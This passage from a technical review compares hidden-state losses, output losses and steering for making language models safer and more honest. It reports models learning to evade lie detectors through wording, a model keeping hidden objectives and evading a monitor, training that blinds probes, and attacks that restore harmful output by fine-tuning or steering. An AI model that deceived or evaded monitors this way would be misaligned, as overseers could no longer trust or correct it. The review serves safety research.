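The argument also holds only if new attacks lead to hidden states like those in the training data. Rerouting's success against unfamiliar attacks is evidence that they do. Its protection is weaker against unfamiliar kinds of harm, which suggests that these lead to less similar states.

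The weakest assumption is that moving the hidden states permanently blocks the harmful answer. Rerouting's standard recipe changes no weights after layer 20, so those layers can still turn the original states into harmful text. An attacker who restores the original states at layer 20, by editing them or by further training, gets the harmful answer back. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored suppressed knowledge.

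An output loss can also provide this protection, and LAT is the main example. It trains with an output loss and reduced attack success by about as much as rerouting did, as far as the two papers can be compared. If a model refuses under every perturbation of its hidden state up to length ε, then no state within that distance of the original leads to the harmful answer. Rerouting changes which states harmful text produces, while LAT can also change what later layers do with those states.

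The advantage over ordinary output training seems to come from covering hidden states that ordinary training on the same prompts would not produce or would not correct. Either a hidden-state loss or an adversary can do this. Adding LAT's adversary to representation misdirection also helped, which suggests that the adversary is useful with either kind of loss. A cleaner test would change only the loss and keep the texts, adapter and adversary the same.

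### When a probe becomes part of training

Training on a direction can make that direction less useful for monitoring. Suppose true statements score 6 on a reading vector, lies score 2, and a monitor flags anything below 4. If training adds 5 to every answer's score, lies score 7 and the monitor misses them. Raising the threshold to 9 would fix this, because the two groups are still 4 apart. But if training used a cosine loss and the loss reached zero, the hidden states for true statements and lies would point in the same direction, so a monitor could not use direction to tell them apart.

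Recalibration would not help if the model learned to lie while in hidden states that the probe scores as honest. This may explain why fixed probes failed in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

Training can also use a probe without passing a gradient through it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tried both approaches on Gemma 3 1B. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and DPO trained it to prefer the reply the probe scored as least toxic over the one scored as most toxic. The second method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of toxicity, so the gradient did pass through the probe.

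The last three columns give the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random nontoxic one. The original model's answers were toxic 22% to 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
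| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, probe penalty | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The penalty slightly weakened the probes it used, but new probes worked as well as before. DPO with a text classifier reduced probe accuracy the most, even though it involved no probe, so ordinary output training can also make a monitor out of date. Wehner and Fritz ran a single seed and describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% means little.

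The best evidence on deception comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). They built 65,000 examples in which a model's instructions contain an awkward fact that the model can either report or deny. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Undetected lies earned a reward of 2, truthful answers 1 and detected lies −1, to imitate human labellers who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them to it.

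If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. At t = 0.7 that is −0.1, much worse than the 1 it would earn for honesty. Lying pays only if the model finds lies that the detector misses, each of which earns 2. Three of the trained Llama 3.1 8B models show how much this depends on the detector and the algorithm:

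| Training | Lies the detector caught in labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO trains a model on answers it generates itself, so the model can learn which lies the detector misses. DPO trains on answers written in advance, which gives the model less chance to learn this. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

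The strength of the penalty for moving output probabilities away from a reference model also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With the weakest penalty, the model repeated a stock phrase about responding with caution, which evidently kept the detector from flagging its lies.

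The trained model evaded the probe through its wording. Changing its own hidden states would not have helped, because the probe read the original model's states. A hidden-state loss lacks this protection because it changes the same states it scores. However, methods such as LoRRA train on fixed texts, so the model cannot search for successful lies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. This is encouraging for larger models, although 14% is still high given how many lies the detector catches.

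The detectors transferred poorly between datasets. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the test set wrongly flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest answers, while a detector trained on MASK flagged 67%. The figures for Llama were 0.3% and 3.7%. Detectors trained on other models' text also did badly on the model's own writing. Losses for honesty may have the same weakness, since LoRRA computes its contrast vectors from existing answers rather than from lies the model generated itself.

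### Honesty training with an output loss

Output training can also target honesty directly. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. The loss is cross-entropy on both turns, so the model learns to make some mistakes as well as admit them.

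The model was tested on four long tasks that were very different from its training data. In each, the system prompt gave the model a hidden objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective secret. The original model always denied having a hidden objective when asked afterwards. After training, the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

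The trained model became more honest under questioning, but it carried out its hidden objectives as often as before and evaded a monitor equally well. This result is hard to compare with LoRRA's on MASK, which measures lies in the answers themselves. Li, Phuong and Tan needed only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whereas a hidden-state loss requires access to the weights.

Reinforcement learning can reward a model more for admitting ignorance than for answering falsely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a false answer. With a simpler reward that scored both the same, the models soon almost never declined to answer. This kind of training requires a way to check which answers are correct.

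*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between the two columns of the grid. The method trains an adapter and a small linear layer to predict, from the last hidden state of a question, how likely the model is to answer correctly. In the first stage, the target is the share of the model's sampled answers that agree with its main answer. If 16 of 20 agree, the target is 0.8, and a prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.04. The second stage corrects the predictions using 1,000 questions whose answers have been checked. This achieved about 98% of the performance possible with over 560,000 such questions. The loss depends on a hidden state but sets no target for it, and the training produces a confidence estimate rather than a more honest answer.

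Output training has done better than steering in direct comparisons. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* summarises an Anthropic study in which fine-tuning on honest answers raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, or 65% with suitable prompts, while honesty steering vectors did worse than simple fine-tuning and prompting. In the experiments by Casademunt and colleagues, honesty fine-tuning brought out far more facts from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model than any other method, including steering with a mean-difference vector. Steering is only a rough stand-in for training on hidden states with a method like LoRRA, so these results don't settle how such training compares with output losses.

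Casademunt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the censored models on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to honesty, made them more truthful, while training them on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. LoRRA also takes its training text from Alpaca, although its loss does not train the model to reproduce that text. An adapter trained on the same Alpaca answers with plain cross-entropy would therefore be a useful control for LoRRA.

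## How these losses differ from steering at inference time

LoRRA in effect builds the steering into the model during training. Steering with contrast vectors requires running each new text under a truthful and an untruthful instruction to compute the shift in its hidden states. A model trained with LoRRA processes the text without either instruction, so its adapter has to produce a suitable shift from the text alone.

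Because the two instructions never change, the contrast vector depends only on the neutral text, and a large enough network could learn to predict it exactly. A small adapter can only approximate it. Suppose one number x in the neutral hidden state determines the shift, and training covers two texts.

| Text | x | Contrast vector | Fixed vector (training average) | Adapter that learned 0.1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
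| Training | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Training | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| New | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On the new text, the fixed vector is off by 0.7 and the adapter by 0.4.

### Steering scores on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues' MC1 scores for the Llama 2 chat models follow the same order. ActAdd, an earlier method, adds one fixed vector, which the version tested here takes from the last tokens of the truthful and untruthful prompts.

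| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Contrast vectors beat LoRRA by 5.6 and 6.5 points but took more than three times the usual computation. LoRRA achieved about two thirds of their gain without extra computation per answer. It also did much better than the fixed vectors, which suggests that the best shift depends on the text. The reading vector may also have done worse because principal component analysis does not always find the best direction.

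The compute used to train with LoRRA is easy to recover. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the longest run, with 1,280 texts, takes as much as about 7,700 forward passes. Contrast vectors need at least two extra forward passes per text at inference, so they use the same amount of compute after about 3,800 texts of similar length.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report newer steering scores in *EasySteer*, a paper on steering software. They computed vectors from one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Another language model judged the written answers. Transfer between halves of TruthfulQA is easier than transfer from Alpaca, so the gains are not comparable with those above. The table includes LoReFT, the low-rank form of ReFT.

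| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.6% | 43.5% |
| | Mean difference | 56.8% | 45.9% |
| | Principal component | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| | LoReFT | 53.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 55.1% | 27.2% |
| | Mean difference | 60.1% | 30.1% |
| | Principal component | 59.2% | 28.5% |
| | LoReFT | 56.4% | 33.4% |

The largest multiple-choice gain, 12.1 points on Llama, came with a gain of only 1.8 points in written answers, about one standard error. Zou and colleagues scored only multiple-choice answers, so their gains may also overstate how much more often the models would write true answers.

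### Why changes at several layers compound

Suppose a prompt produces the total shifts in the second column below, and each layer passes earlier shifts on unchanged.

| Layer | Total shift under the prompt | Part that is new since the previous row | Result of adding the total shift at every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Adding the full shift at each layer counts the early parts several times. Adding only the new parts would give the right totals.

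Zou and colleagues recompute the contrast vector after steering each layer, which fits each vector to the hidden state it changes, but the shifts can still add up across layers. This may be why they used a coefficient of only 0.25, at eight layers of the smaller model and ten of the larger one. If the contrast vectors were all equal and every shift persisted, the total shifts would be 2 and 2.5 times one vector. LoRRA avoids this buildup because its loss penalizes a total shift that overshoots the target. Its α of 5 therefore applies to the total shift, so the total shifts under the two methods may differ much less than their coefficients do.

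A loss on hidden states can also train a steering rule without changing any weights. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a small module to reproduce the shifts that a prompt causes. At each token, the module adds

shift = α × ReLU(h · w + b) × z

Here h is the token's hidden state, z is a fixed direction, and w and b determine how strongly to push. If α is 1, the module adds 2z when h · w + b is 2 and nothing when h · w + b is −1. Heyman and Vandeputte chose this form because prompts turned out to shift some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods push every token equally.

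The loss is the squared distance between the hidden states with the module and those under the prompt. In one version, modules at every layer train jointly to match the total shifts, so compounding raises the loss, as it does in LoRRA. The trained modules did better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. The target is less ambitious than LoRRA's because it copies the effect of one prompt instead of multiplying the difference between two by five. However, the training data can leave out answers on which the prompt failed, so the module could outperform the prompt.

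### Conditional steering against harmful requests

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a simpler conditional rule to make Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, refuse harmful requests. They computed a reading vector for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when a jailbreak made the model comply.

Adding the vector to every hidden state could make harmless requests look harmful too. The conditional rule, which Zou and colleagues call piecewise, instead uses

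new R = R + sign(Rᵀv) v

R is the hidden state, v is the reading vector, and Rᵀv is their dot product. The sign is +1 if the hidden state already points toward harmfulness and −1 if it points away. With v = (1, 0), the two operations give:

| Request | R | Plain addition | Piecewise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Harmless | (−0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |

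Plain addition moves the harmless request to the harmful side, while the piecewise rule moves it further from that side. The piecewise rule works only if zero separates the two groups. If harmful requests scored 3 and harmless ones scored 1, the rule would push both in the harmful direction.

Zou and colleagues tested the model on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell gives the share of harmless instructions the model followed, then the share of harmful ones it refused. The manual jailbreak is an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement.

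| Steering | No attack | Manual jailbreak | Optimised suffix (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94%, 99% | 98%, 65% | 98%, 16% |
| Plain addition | 86%, 99% | 95%, 78% | 92%, 81% |
| Piecewise rule | 88%, 99% | 96%, 84% | 92%, 83% |

Both kinds of steering greatly improved refusals under attack. Without an attack, refusals had almost no room to improve, and plain addition lost about 20 useful answers out of 250. The piecewise rule lost about 15, so it did not solve this problem. Its largest advantage over plain addition was 84% against 78% under the manual jailbreak, a difference of less than two standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. The GCG suffix was general-purpose, so the test does not show how well steering would withstand a suffix optimised against the steered model.

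Later methods make the condition more flexible. According to Wehner and colleagues, some methods steer only when a probe or similarity score indicates that the input needs it, and others vary the steering strength.

### Direct Hidden-State Alignment

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang et al., September 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of what methods can achieve without changing a model's weights. Its method first looks for attention heads that affect a preference, then learns small edits to their outputs.

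To find the heads, the researchers set one component's output to zero and measure how much the model's preference for the desired answer changes. If the preference score falls from 3 to 1 without the component, the component's effect is +2, and it supports the desired answer. If the score rises from 3 to 4, the effect is −1, and the component works against that answer. On 283 of 300 questions, Llama 3 8B had at least one attention layer with an effect above 0.5 and another with an effect below −0.5. The researchers test whole layers first, then the heads in the layers with the largest consistent effects, and usually keep eight heads.

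For each of these heads, they learn an edit to its output h:

new h = h + α g(h)

The function g is either a constant vector or a low-rank matrix multiplied by h. Training uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, with the unedited model as the reference. This is therefore an output loss, and it trains only the edits, which have between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with DPO, LoReFT and BiPO, which learns a steering vector from preference pairs. In the first task, the model had to answer from a supplied text that contradicts common knowledge. For this task, the table gives the share of outputs that contained the desired answer, then the share that contained only that answer. In the second task, the model summarised forum posts, and the score is how often a judge preferred its summary to a human's.

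| Method | Answers, Llama 3 8B | Answers, Qwen2 7B | Summaries, GPT-J 6B | Summaries, LION (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59%, 4% | 39%, 0% | 44% | 71% |
| DPO | 89%, 44% | 79%, 4% | 62% | 85% |
| BiPO | 82%, 71% | 85%, 75% | 52% | 78% |
| LoReFT | 83%, 52% | 90%, 77% | 47% | 67% |
| Direct alignment, all tokens | 82%, 0% | 83%, 16% | 62% | 79% |
| Direct alignment, prompt tokens only | 83%, 65% | 67%, 25% | 53% | 83% |
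| DPO, then direct alignment, all tokens | 89%, 48% | 89%, 40% | 69% | 86% |

On GPT-J, editing all tokens came within 0.4 points of DPO (95% interval: 3.9 points worse to 3.1 better). On LION, it was 5.6 points worse than DPO, while editing only prompt tokens was 1.9 points worse, a gap that could be due to chance. Neither setting was reliably better than the other, so reporting only the better one for each model makes the method look stronger than a user could expect it to be.

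Llama scored 0% partly because of how its answers were formatted. For example, one answer gave the right name but added the person's occupation. Still, BiPO and LoReFT did far better on this measure for Qwen, so the new way of choosing heads is not clearly an advantage on this task.

A third task was to steer GPT-2 Large toward positive film reviews. Editing four attention heads, using 256 numbers in total, matched DPO's sentiment score. It also changed the output probabilities slightly less than DPO did (a divergence from the starting model of about 0.0166, compared with 0.0183).

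The DPO models were existing public models trained on different data and with different amounts of computation, so the study can't show which method teaches a model more from the same examples. The study also didn't test honesty or harmlessness. Its question-answering task even rewards false statements when the supplied text is wrong. In one example, the model was supposed to answer that the luxury group Kering owns the football club Arsenal.

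### Whether the weights need to change

These results suggest that a model often doesn't need its weights changed if it can already produce the preferred behaviour. The starting models could write decent summaries and copy an answer from a text, and a few edits made them do so more reliably. The same should hold for honesty to the extent that a model already represents the truth but fails to state it.

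The distinction between editing weights and editing hidden states is also less sharp than it seems. After an attention head produces h, the model multiplies it by a matrix P. If a low-rank edit adds αCh at every token, the result is

P(h + αCh) = (P + αPC)h

The right-hand side is an ordinary head with a changed weight matrix. For example, if P is 2, h is 3 and the edit adds half of h, the result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Changing P to 3 instead also gives 9. A constant vector added at every token becomes a bias, a fixed number added to each entry of the output. So developers could build either kind of edit into the model permanently. They couldn't do this exactly for the piecewise rule or for an edit that applies only to prompt tokens, because no single matrix can reproduce the condition.

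*First-Order Steering* (2026) translates in the other direction, from trained weight changes to steering vectors. It treats steering as a first-order approximation of a weight update, which keeps only the part of the effect proportional to the change. For example, if the true effect of a change s were s + s², the approximation would be s, which is close at s = 0.1 (0.1 instead of 0.11) but poor at s = 1 (1 instead of 2). The resulting vectors controlled both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

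### Undoing, adjusting and serving

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt models, describes fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights unchanged as easy to reverse. LoRRA falls between the two. A developer who keeps the adapter separate can switch it off, and one who has merged it into the weights can subtract it if they still have a copy.

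Steering is easier to adjust. An operator can change its strength for each request or use it only for some users. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested a single trained edit at ten strengths. LoRRA's α is part of the training target, so changing it requires retraining. Multiplying the finished adapter by 0.5 avoids retraining, but the hidden states may not move exactly half as far, because later layers don't respond in proportion.

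Unlike a merged adapter, steering with fixed vectors slows the model down. The arithmetic takes little compute, but the software has to interrupt the model to apply the vectors. Xu and colleagues measured the slowdown on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, using vectors of zeros so that the answers stayed the same. The table gives the drop in tokens per second.

| Steering | Many requests at once, up to 128 tokens | Many requests at once, up to 2,048 tokens | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens |
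|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| All layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

When many requests ran at once, steering all 28 layers reduced speed by only about two percentage points more than steering one. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from having the steering machinery in place at all, and it would probably be proportionally smaller in a larger model. Poor software causes a larger slowdown. On long batched outputs, an older steering library was 22 times slower than the new one. Contrast vectors take a lot of compute even with good software.

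When a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without a steering vector or a probe. An adapter merged into the weights comes with the model, but it gives little protection if the original model is also public, as Llama 2 was, because an attacker can use the original. If only the trained version is public, the attacker has to modify it, for example by steering. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its compliance with harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%. Training can make steering harder along the direction used in training, as Ackerman found with representation tuning, but an attacker can choose a different direction.
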